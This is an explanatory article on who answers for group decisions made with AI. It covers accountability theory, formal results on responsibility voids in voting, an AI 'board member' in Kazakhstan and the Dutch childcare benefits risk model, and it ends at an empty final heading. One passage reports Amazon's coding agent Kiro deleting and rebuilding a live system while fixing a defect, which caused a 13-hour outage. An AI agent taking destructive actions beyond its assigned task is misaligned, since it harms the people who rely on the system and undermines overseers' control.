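# Who answers for group decisions made with AI

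## What it means to answer for a group decision made with AI

Being accountable for a decision that a group made with AI means having to explain it, justify it and bear its consequences. Hiring panels, government agencies and citizens' assemblies now use AI to search for evidence, rank applicants, merge opinions and write up results. Much of the thinking about who is accountable comes from public administration and moral philosophy, because large organisations had trouble identifying a responsible person long before they used software.

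Suppose a city council appoints a panel of five to fill a senior post. A commercial model ranks the two hundred applications, and the panel adopts the top ten as its shortlist after a brief meeting. All five members sign. One applicant meets every published requirement, but the model ranks her 140th because it does not recognise the foreign institute that issued her qualification. Nobody wanted to exclude her. The members relied on the ranking, the personnel department chose the product, and the vendor had warned in its documentation that unusual qualifications might score badly. The error is an ordinary one. A post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) points out that a computer cannot use a kind of data in its decision if it is not equipped to receive it.

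If the council's appeals board can summon the panel's chair, demand reasons and order a new shortlist, the chair is accountable. Moral responsibility depends on whether anyone deserves blame, given what each person knew and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or undergo punishment, and the council may owe the applicant compensation even if no one there behaved badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing narrowly on who must pay leaves out much of what makes responsibility useful. The applicant might receive compensation without ever learning why the panel rejected her, or she might get a full explanation and an apology but no money, with nobody to blame.

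### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish, but can expose bad conduct and leave parliament to press the minister. Bovens insists that some sanction, formal or informal, be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

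Bovens's definition of accountability is deliberately narrow and doesn't include transparency or participation. A vendor that publishes its model's documentation is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but no particular body has to read the documentation or act on it. Residents who comment on a plan beforehand are participating in it, but accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

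*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reads Bovens as leaving four questions to each institution: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The person who answers need not be the one who caused the harm. An institution may pick someone for their position, their ability to explain or their ability to pay. People who suffered the harm, or their representatives, have a claim to a place in the forum. So the panel's chair can properly answer for the shortlist even if she never used the software, and that seems fair if she knew about this duty when she took the job.

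### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought that the usual solutions, which hold either the person at the top or everyone together responsible, distorted the idea of responsibility. Bovens adds that time makes the problem worse, because committee members write rules and then leave before anyone finds out that the rules work badly, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

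When many people contribute to a decision, Bovens says a forum can treat the organisation as the actor, call the most senior official, hold any member to account for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last option the most morally adequate. He finds it crude to hold any member to account for the whole, except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. The five-member panel seems to be such an exception, since all five signed, but their signatures do not cover the people outside the panel who were involved through the software, including the vendor's engineers and the buyer in the personnel department.

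Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. It is one of four barriers to accountability that she identified and later restated in a paper with Cooper and other colleagues. The others are the habit of dismissing software errors as unavoidable bugs, the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and licence terms under which software firms own a product but deny responsibility for it.

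According to Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a patient inquirer can still get quite far in working out who is responsible. He asks whether a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. A panel member may plead that the others would have adopted the list without her. If that excuse works for her, it works for every member, and then nobody is responsible for what they did together, which formal theorists call a "responsibility void". Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He also doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse from anyone who was negligent. An executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable can't plead ignorance just because he or she didn't foresee the particular one.

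Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members' individual faults add up to. He proposes naming particular people in advance as overseers, with the knowledge and independence to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame. He admits the irony that this adds more people, when having many people involved is what made responsibility hard to assign.

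### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias raised a difficulty that sorting out contributions would not remove. He argued that a person can justly answer for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has that control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

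A machine that learns while it runs does not fit this arrangement, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

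Much of this may not apply to the hiring panel. Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning while in use. A ranking model that stays fixed after training is still opaque, since nobody can read its rules off the numbers inside it, but the vendor or the council can test it on sample applications. Matthias also dismissed the idea that a human expert should check each result, but his example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, which people build because no expert is available. The panel has five people whose job is to judge applicants, and if they lack control over the shortlist, that is partly because they did not use the control they had.

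### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over, and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

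One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and for weeks, managers had tolerated the faulty pipe that set off the accident. News coverage nevertheless blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story left out the designers, managers and regulators.

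Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Nissenbaum had used it as an example of many hands, because so many programmers and executives were involved that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to see. Yet the technicians did not become a crumple zone. By the time the press reported the story, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly soon after a well-publicised accident.

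In an office, the person who approved the AI's output is likely to be the one who answers for the decision. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that compulsory human review often protects the organisation, which can point to the reviewer when something goes wrong. They count review as genuine only if the reviewer learns why the system proposes an action, has time to consider it, and can refuse it in a way the system cannot bypass.

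Any of these problems can produce an accountability gap, meaning a harmful outcome for which nobody, or the wrong person or body, has to answer. But they need different remedies. Where there are too many contributors, an inquiry can assign much of the responsibility by establishing who did what. Where no contributor had enough control, investigators can establish every fact and still find nobody to blame, so it is more useful to decide beforehand whether to use the system at all and who will pay if it fails. Where the wrong contributor took the blame, investigators need to keep investigating after they find a culprit.

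### Does choosing the system settle the matter?

Sceptics about responsibility gaps reply that the person or body that chose to use the system remains answerable. Medsker and Virmani hold that what looks like a machine's decision results from objectives, constraints and permissions that people selected. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$812.

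Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning of the dangers, but he calls that "a different point" from answering for what one lift did on one day. Nor did he think statistics could settle the individual case, since the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best does not rule out a failure in this one. Thompson's standard of negligence, which he framed for officials and not for machines, supports the opposite conclusion because it requires only that mistakes of that kind were probable. The sceptics have the stronger argument here, because in group decisions about people, the certainty that some errors will occur matters more than which ones they will be. A panel that adopts a ranking of two hundred applicants can expect a few of them to be badly misplaced, and it can look for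 them or offer an appeal.

Their reply leaves open which person should answer. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which engineers had set to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani see this as a crumple zone. But they also want incident reports to name human choices such as permissions, so they disagree with Amazon about whose choice counted. They also grant that the airline's customer was unusually lucky, because his loss was discrete, its cause was simple, and a competent tribunal was available. By contrast, the applicant in 140th place may never find out that a model ranked her.

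### Where AI enters, and what to ask

What members can fairly answer for depends on where in the process they used the system. There are five main points of entry:

- Supplying evidence, for example by summarising each applicant's published work. The members then rely on facts that they did not gather.
- Sorting cases, as the ranking model did. People may never look at the cases near the bottom.
- Combining opinions, or aggregation, which turns many individual judgements into one group result by a vote, a formula or a model.
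- Drafting the conclusion. The group signs reasons that may not be the ones that moved its members.
- Carrying the decision out, for example by sending the rejection letters before anyone has looked again.

Members own a group decision when they feel it is theirs and are ready to defend it and answer for it. When a group uses AI, its members can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Checking also takes time and training. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes operators of the Patriot missile system who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and too little training for the task.

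Two kinds of record matter after a decision. A log is the system's automatic record of its operation, such as inputs, outputs and times. A decision record is the group's own account of what it considered, who said what and why it decided as it did. The appeals board could learn from a log that the panel opened the ranking at 10.02 and adopted it at 10.09, but it would need the decision record to find out whether anyone had objected. Medsker and Virmani want logs made at the moment of action, because an explanation that the same system generates later may be false. EU law also requires logs and human oversight for some systems.

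Cases can be compared on four points: who had the authority to decide; what the AI contributed; who had to answer, to which forum and with what consequences; and what that forum could learn from the records. In the invented case, the five members had the authority and the model sorted the applications, but nobody has to answer until the applicant appeals. If the minutes contain only the final list, the appeals board will have to rely on the chair's account of how the panel used the ranking.

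## How a vote can leave no member responsible

Even with a full record of what each panel member did, the appeals board might not have found anyone to blame. A vote divides control among the members, and each member's share can be too small to stop the decision.

Suppose a council committee of three, Amara, Ben and Carla, decides by majority whether to suspend a family's housing benefit for suspected fraud. The committee suspends it and the family loses its home. The family later turns out to have done nothing wrong. Which of the three is responsible?

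### Who could have stopped it

Recent formal work on this question starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and built counterexamples to it, but computer scientists like it because they can define it exactly. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count a member as responsible for a harmful outcome if it occurred and the member had, at some point in the process, a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They call this counterfactual responsibility.

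If the three vote on paper at the same moment, nobody meets this condition. Had Amara voted no, Ben and Carla could still have carried the measure, and the same is true of each of the others. The result is a responsibility void, whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

The result is different if they vote in turn and each knows the earlier votes. If Amara votes yes, Ben no and Carla yes, Carla is responsible, because the vote was tied when her turn came and a no from her would have defeated the measure. But if Amara and Ben both vote yes, the measure has its majority before Carla votes. Ben could not have guaranteed its defeat either, since Carla might have voted yes after a no from him, so again no one is responsible. If Amara votes no and the other two vote yes, Ben and Carla are both responsible, because either could have defeated the measure with a second no. Formal writers call this diffusion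 of responsibility.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, write the test for votes in turn as a formula. Let γ mean that the outcome is acceptable (here, that the family keeps its benefit) and let v₁ to vₙ be the members' choices in order. Member i is responsible when

¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

In words, the outcome was unacceptable, and, given the votes already cast, member i had a choice that would have kept it acceptable whatever the later votes were.

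Many people would apply a weaker test and ask whether changing one vote would have changed the result if the other votes had stayed the same. The table compares this test with the strict one and with a third, based on which vote made the result certain.

| Amara, Ben, Carla | Who could have guaranteed defeat, voting in turn | Whose vote alone would have changed the result | Whose vote made the result certain |
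|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | nobody | nobody | Ben |
| yes, yes, no | nobody | Amara and Ben | Ben |
| yes, no, yes | Carla | Amara and Carla | Carla |
| no, yes, yes | Ben and Carla | Ben and Carla | Carla |

Under the weaker test, both yes-voters are responsible at 2–1 but nobody is at 3–0, so a committee could protect its members by voting unanimously. Thompson's rule about causes avoids this, because taking away one of the three yes votes makes each of the other two necessary. When members vote in turn, one person always casts the vote that makes the result certain, but holding only that person responsible treats Amara and Ben differently for casting the same vote.

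Mohsen and Naumov discuss a similar case, in which three people vote by paper ballot to kill a cat. They think most people would consider all three responsible, and they point to a "best-effort" test that gives the same result. A vote to spare the cat could never have made things worse for it and might have saved it, so anyone who voted to kill it did less than they could. The test seems right for a committee that votes once, by ballot, but it only makes sense when everybody acts once and at the same time, and many committees work in stages.

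### What a veto changes

The council might try to ensure that someone is always responsible by giving Carla, who votes last, a veto over suspensions. She is then responsible for every suspension, because she could have blocked it. Usually she is the only one, but if Amara votes no and Ben votes yes, Ben is responsible too, because the suspension would not have had a majority without his vote. To make Carla the only person ever responsible, the council would have to let her decide alone and treat the other votes as advice.

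A veto also doesn't help when the harm comes from a refusal. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose the board refuses, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The board was not counterfactually responsible, because the governor might have refused anyway. The governor was not responsible either, because he or she could not overrule the board. If the governor decided first, their positions would be swapped, and neither would be responsible.

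### Elected dictators

Naumov, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and his co-authors have proved several results about how much a group must give up to ensure that somebody always answers for its decisions, all using the strict definition. An "elected dictatorship" is a procedure that always reaches a point where one member can impose any of the available outcomes. The other members may have chosen that person through their earlier moves.

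According to Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), elected dictatorships are the only procedures without voids, provided that the decision is yes or no and everyone knows all the earlier moves. The theorem covers rejections as well as approvals, so Carla's veto doesn't satisfy it, because if Amara and Ben both vote no, nobody could have guaranteed approval. The result fails once there is a third option, such as "maybe". The paper gives a procedure with three outcomes that never has a void, because one member can prevent any particular outcome, yet nobody can impose an outcome. Procedures without voids are harder to describe when members don't know everything the others have done.

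A similar restriction applies to procedures that avoid diffusion, meaning that two members are never responsible for the same outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that if members act one after another and know all earlier moves, such a procedure must be an elected dictatorship, in which the members choose one of themselves to decide alone. If there are only two members, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

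The proof for two members is short given the general theorem. However the process unfolds, one of the two eventually becomes dictator, so it can be treated as a game won by whoever becomes dictator first. In a finite game with two players, no draws and no hidden moves, one player can always force a win. That player can therefore become dictator and impose any outcome they like, which means they had complete control from the start.

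An elected dictatorship can still allow diffusion of responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's model of US lawmaking, Congress is a dictator because it can drop a bill or pass it over the President's veto. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have made it law. The model treats Congress as a single actor, so it leaves out the two-thirds majorities that an override needs and the responsibility voids within Congress that come with them.

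The diffusion theorem does not cover paper ballots. Naumov and Tao mention that a majority vote on paper has no dictator and no diffusion. Avoiding both is a limited achievement, because no one is ever responsible in such a vote.

A committee that advises a named official, who then decides, is an "elected dictatorship", though the phrase makes this ordinary arrangement sound sinister. It may work well for suspending benefits, because the family would know whose decision to challenge. It would work poorly where the committee exists to prevent any one person from holding the power.

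### Responsibility for the void itself

A group can also keep its voting rule and, if nobody could have prevented the harm, look for someone who could have made sure that somebody was responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. In their example, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the organisers assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If they assigned it to no one, the programme chair is responsible for leaving nobody responsible.

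In the benefit case, this gives a sensible answer for the votes that the strict test could not handle. When Amara and Ben both voted yes, either could have avoided the void by voting no, because someone would then have been responsible for any suspension. So both have second-order responsibility, and Carla has none.

If there is a void at the second order too, the idea can be repeated. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n members each act once, in a fixed order and with full knowledge, somebody is always responsible at order n or below, as long as an acceptable outcome was possible at the start. But the guarantee means less at higher orders. They imagine three factories that decide in turn whether to dump a pollutant, each with enough to kill all the fish in a river. If the first factory dumps, it has third-order responsibility, which means it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible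 for the fact that nobody is responsible. An appeals board would struggle to charge anyone with that. Computing whether responsibility up to a given order closes every void is also very hard in general, and each further order makes it harder.

### Several people who could each have stopped it

In an August 2026 paper, Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a goal. A procedure has "peer k-oversight" if at least k participants are responsible for each harmful outcome. With two-oversight, a single careless or malicious participant can't do harm unless another also fails to prevent it. This resembles the separation of duties in information security, where different users must carry out the crucial steps of a process.

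Mohsen and Naumov's main example is a company that uses AI agents to decide which of three lakes each of its six factories discharges waste into. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories use it. A single agent that controls every factory is responsible for any deaths. If three agents each control two suitably chosen factories, two agents are responsible whenever fish die. Two agents would have been enough to achieve this. Mohsen and Naumov prove the general result that if any allocation of the decisions gives k-oversight, some allocation among just k participants does too. They also give an efficient method that finds such an allocation or shows that none exists. Reallocating the decisions changes who controls each step of the procedure but leaves its steps and outcomes the same.

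The method produces an odd-looking arrangement for two people when applied to the three votes on the family's benefit. Amara casts the first vote. If she votes no, she also casts the second and Ben casts the third. If she votes yes, Ben casts both remaining votes. Either of them can now secure two noes, so the arrangement amounts to giving each a veto.

The efficiency claim is limited because the method needs a complete map of the possible moves, which can double in size with every yes-or-no choice. More seriously, "responsible" in these models means only that a participant had the power to prevent the harm. An AI agent can have that power without being able to justify itself to a forum or suffer any consequence. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, the legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers, but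 the models don't establish which of the two should answer.

### When software combines the members' reasons

So far the members have voted on the suspension itself. Now suppose the council's rules permit suspension only if the family had undeclared income and knew they had to declare it. Amara accepts both points. Ben thinks the family had undeclared income but misunderstood the form. Carla thinks the family knew the rule, but doesn't believe they had undeclared income. In a vote on the suspension, Ben and Carla would defeat it 2–1.

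But the council's software polls the members on each point separately, takes the majority view on each and applies the rule. Both points pass 2–1, so the software approves the suspension, although two of the three members reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The software can even suspend a benefit that all three members would have left alone. This happens if a third condition requires the sum to be large enough to justify suspension and each member rejects a different condition, because every condition still passes 2–1. Jiang and Naumov describe the same pattern in hiring, where each panel member finds a candidate unacceptable on one criterion, but on every criterion a majority finds the candidate acceptable.

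A spreadsheet could do this counting, but when a language model reads the members' comments, works out their views on each point and drafts a decision, the members may not notice which rule it has applied. One good reason to count by points is that the decision then follows from stated findings, which an appeals board can check one at a time. If the members voted only on the result, they would reject the suspension even though majorities of them accepted each of the grounds for it.

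Philosophers disagree about who is responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), take the dilemma as evidence that a group can hold a judgement that its members do not share. They argue that an organised group which can form judgements and act on them can bear responsibility in its own right, because otherwise people could arrange their affairs so that harm was nobody's fault. In their view, this does not excuse the members, who may also be to blame for their own parts. In the family's case, the council would answer for the decision, much as Bovens allows a forum to treat an organisation as the actor.

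In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees look for responsible individuals instead. A single member can rarely guarantee the result under a rule like this one, so they ask whether the member failed to take the most effective action against it. As Jiang and Naumov summarise their theorem, a procedure of this kind that has no voids must either be a dictatorship or allow "fragmentation", in which different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. In the case with three conditions, fragmentation would mean that each member answered for the findings they had supported, but nobody answered for the suspension, which is what the family is complaining about.

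Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte argue in *The Problem of No Hands* (2022) that the answer depends on whether members may vote against their own beliefs. If Ben had denied that there was undeclared income, that point would have failed and the family would have kept its benefit. They conclude that the dilemma contains no responsibility void if such a vote counts as an option, although other procedures based on criteria can still produce one. Their logic is sound, but Ben would have had to put a finding he believed to be false into an official record. It seems fairer to ask him why he did not object when he saw a result he disagreed with.

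On the strict test, the official who set the software to count by points is not responsible for the suspension. Choosing a vote on the result would not have guaranteed that the family kept its benefit, because the members could still have voted to suspend it. But if the choice of rule counts as the first move in the procedure, the official may well have second-order responsibility, because another rule, such as a final decision by a named member, would have ensured that somebody answered for any suspension.

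Moral blame depends on what the official knew. An official who knew that the software could approve what most members rejected, and who did not ask them to confirm its result, was negligent by Thompson's standard. A confirming vote would have stopped this suspension. If counting by points was a default setting that the vendor never documented, more of the blame belongs to the vendor. The members also share the blame if they saw the result and could have refused it.

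### A machine with a vote

In those cases the software only combined people's votes, but in October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system had its own vote on the fund's board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced the system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), as a "digital independent member". SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. In *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, Marabai (2025) reported for Euronews that it could vote on strategic and financial matters.

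According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI has taken part in six board meetings. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said at a briefing covered in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) that each meeting considers three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on each one and votes accordingly. It had voted for nearly all of them, as had the other members. Where the others were unanimous, its vote cannot have changed the result. Fergana, a regional news agency, asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

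The vote may have no legal force. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply in January 2026, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. Under Article 54(1) of the country's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person, meaning a human being, can be a director. The regulator said the rule is mandatory for all such companies, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and carries personal and fiduciary responsibility.

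The fund had relied on a separate law about itself, under which its board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*, a legal analysis, finds this defence weak because the fund's own law sets no criteria for board members, so the general company law applies. The fund kept SKAI in its account of the board after the regulator's reply. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page from its 2025 report that mentions changes as late as April 2026, lists SKAI as one of eight members at the end of 2025.

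Company law elsewhere is also an obstacle to appointing an AI director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so another company can hold one of the other seats. But a company is a legal person, which a court can order to pay damages, and an AI system is not.

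SKAI's independence is doubtful as well. The fund's page does not list it among the four independent directors, despite the earlier announcement. Kazakhstan's AI ministry owns the underlying model, and the system runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Human members must declare conflicts of interest and abstain where they have one, and a human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom in this way would have a conflict to declare.

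If a machine sat in Carla's seat and voted yes after one yes and one no, the strict test would make the machine the only responsible member. An appeals board could not hold it to a justification or impose a penalty that it would feel, so the appeals board would have to turn to whoever appointed it. At Samruk-Kazyna that is the government, which is the sole shareholder and which the directors answer to. The prime minister, who leads that government, also chairs Samruk-Kazyna's board.

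## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

On 15 January 2021 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet over the treatment of parents who had claimed childcare benefit. For years, officials had treated parents who made small mistakes as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums, sometimes more than €100,000. A risk model that learned from past cases had selected some of these parents for checks. According to the records, the model discriminated against people without Dutch nationality, but most of the financial ruin came from repayment rules that applied regardless of how a family was selected for checks. The affair nevertheless became a standard example of harm by algorithm, which is a broader claim than the records support.

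The benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority's benefits department pays in advance and checks afterwards, which makes the system vulnerable to abuse. From 2011, political choices pushed the department towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

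### How the model scored applications

Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that earlier checks had found correct or incorrect. The finance ministry explained how the model worked in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored all draft awards of childcare and housing benefit on a set of indicators. For childcare these included the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. If applications with long distances had more often proved wrong, the model set a threshold, such as 10 kilometres, and raised the score of any application above it. Indicators that had better separated correct applications from incorrect ones counted more towards the score.

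The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Caseworkers then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the cutoff is unclear. An employee told the data protection authority that caseworkers received the 100 highest, while the department said that in principle they checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. According to the ministry's letter, the number also depended on how many caseworkers were free. Whether a family with a given score was checked could therefore depend on how busy caseworkers were that month.

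One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk score, though never enough on its own to get an application selected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory, because the department could have used something less intrusive. A foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, which none of the indicators measured. In April 2022 the ministry told parliament about another indicator linked to nationality, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which staff had included to estimate how long someone had been in the country (Ministerie van Financiën,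 2022).

The model was self-learning in the sense that staff regularly retrained it on new cases. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that this produced a "discriminatory loop". Such a loop was a real danger because the new cases included ones the model had selected, and caseworkers had judged them by very strict rules. But staff also added cases chosen at random, and nationality counted for less as the model received more correct applications from foreigners. Staff dropped nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted anything.

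The trained model produced a scorecard that listed the indicators and their values, so the department could see that the model took nationality into account. This makes it different from the kind of machine Matthias described, whose maker cannot control its rules.

### What the reviewers knew

The model selected applications for review but did not itself stop anyone's benefit. A caseworker decided each selected application without knowing why the model had selected it. The tax authority admitted this in writing to the data protection authority, and the ministry added in its 2021 letter that caseworkers did not know the score either. Amnesty's complaint that reviewers received no reasons was therefore correct.

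One argument for hiding the score is that a caseworker who doesn't know an application scored 0.95 cannot simply defer to the number. But caseworkers weren't given the reasons either, so they couldn't tell a parent what had prompted the check. Although they could clear individual files, they had no way to notice that the model mostly selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality, or to correct the selection.

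Caseworkers checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents. If the parent didn't send them, or the department failed to record them properly, the parent could wrongly lose the benefit. By law, the department had to send a reminder and wait before it stopped a payment. In some work processes, it stopped the payment and sent the reminder at the same time, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the department's own study of what happened to people after the model selected them.

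Some officials did see the scores. In December 2021 the Ministry of Finance told parliament that the department's investigations into organised fraud had not used the model. It corrected this in April 2022, after questions from journalists. A screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of suspected abuse, and could pass them on to fraud investigators and to caseworkers who carried out intensive checks.

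### How much of the harm came from the model

The department's study found that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and that caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Of the more than 80,000 people affected, about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the childcare scandal. The government now recognises just over 43,000 victims, so the model selected roughly one in eight. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the department counted the overlap in January 2024, before the government had finished assessing claims. Even so, most victims came to the department's attention in some other way.

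Staff compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks to find out whether the model led to harsher treatment. For childcare benefit, the other files came from a check on people who received large amounts. When parents had not fully answered a request for documents, caseworkers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model, but in only 14 of 197 from the other check. The two groups contained almost the same number of recognised victims, 146 and 145 out of 500, excluding those the researchers had deliberately included. However, caseworkers more often marked people in the model's group for future manual checks, though they seldom asked them for new evidence afterwards.

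This is good evidence that the model did not make caseworkers harsher, but it can't show that they were fair. The department may have treated both groups equally badly, and nobody assessed whether the model had been right to select a person or whether the decision that followed was lawful. The department's own staff read the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

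The rules explain more of the damage. Under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, a caseworker could stop the benefit and reclaim it because a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. The ministry concedes that checks meant to prevent large repayments often caused them. Officials could also label a parent's debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence", which could prevent the parent from getting an affordable payment plan. Nearly 12 per cent of the childcare applications that the model selected received this label, compared with less than 1 per cent of those for housing benefit. The study suggests this was because officials sometimes applied the label to any debt above a certain amount.

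Officials could also discriminate without the model. A special team set up in 2013 to fight organised fraud often investigated childcare agencies. The data protection authority found two cases in which the department had requested the details of all applicants with a particular nationality after a tip about fraud.

Most of the victims would probably have been harmed even if the model had never been used. Many checks would have ended in a small correction if not for the all-or-nothing approach. The unequal selection was still wrong in itself, even for people who lost no money, and those who chose the indicators and kept them in use are responsible for it.

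### The chain of contributors

*Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament into anti-fraud policy, blames all three branches of the state. Members of parliament approved badly designed laws, failed to fix them and pressed for a harder line on fraud. Governments cut the agencies' budgets and counted on recovering wrongly paid benefits, which gave officials a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The benefits department acted unlawfully. Administrative judges knew of distressing cases and ignored them. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

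The model's builders had a smaller part. In a further letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën (2021) said that data analysts and enforcement staff used past experience to decide which indicators to offer the model. Their managers evaluated its technical performance and what it yielded, but the ministry admits that they gave too little thought to its purpose and its results as a whole. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman had questioned the nationality indicator. After the department explained it, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory by design but warned that they could be in effect.

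This is the problem of many hands, but unlike in a paper ballot where nobody could have changed the result, several of these people could have prevented a particular family's ruin on their own. A judge who heard an appeal could have annulled the repayment whatever everyone else had done, which makes the judge responsible on Mohsen and Naumov's strict test. But the 93,000 selected applications led to 3,700 objections and only 334 appeals, so few cases reached a judge.

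### Who had to answer

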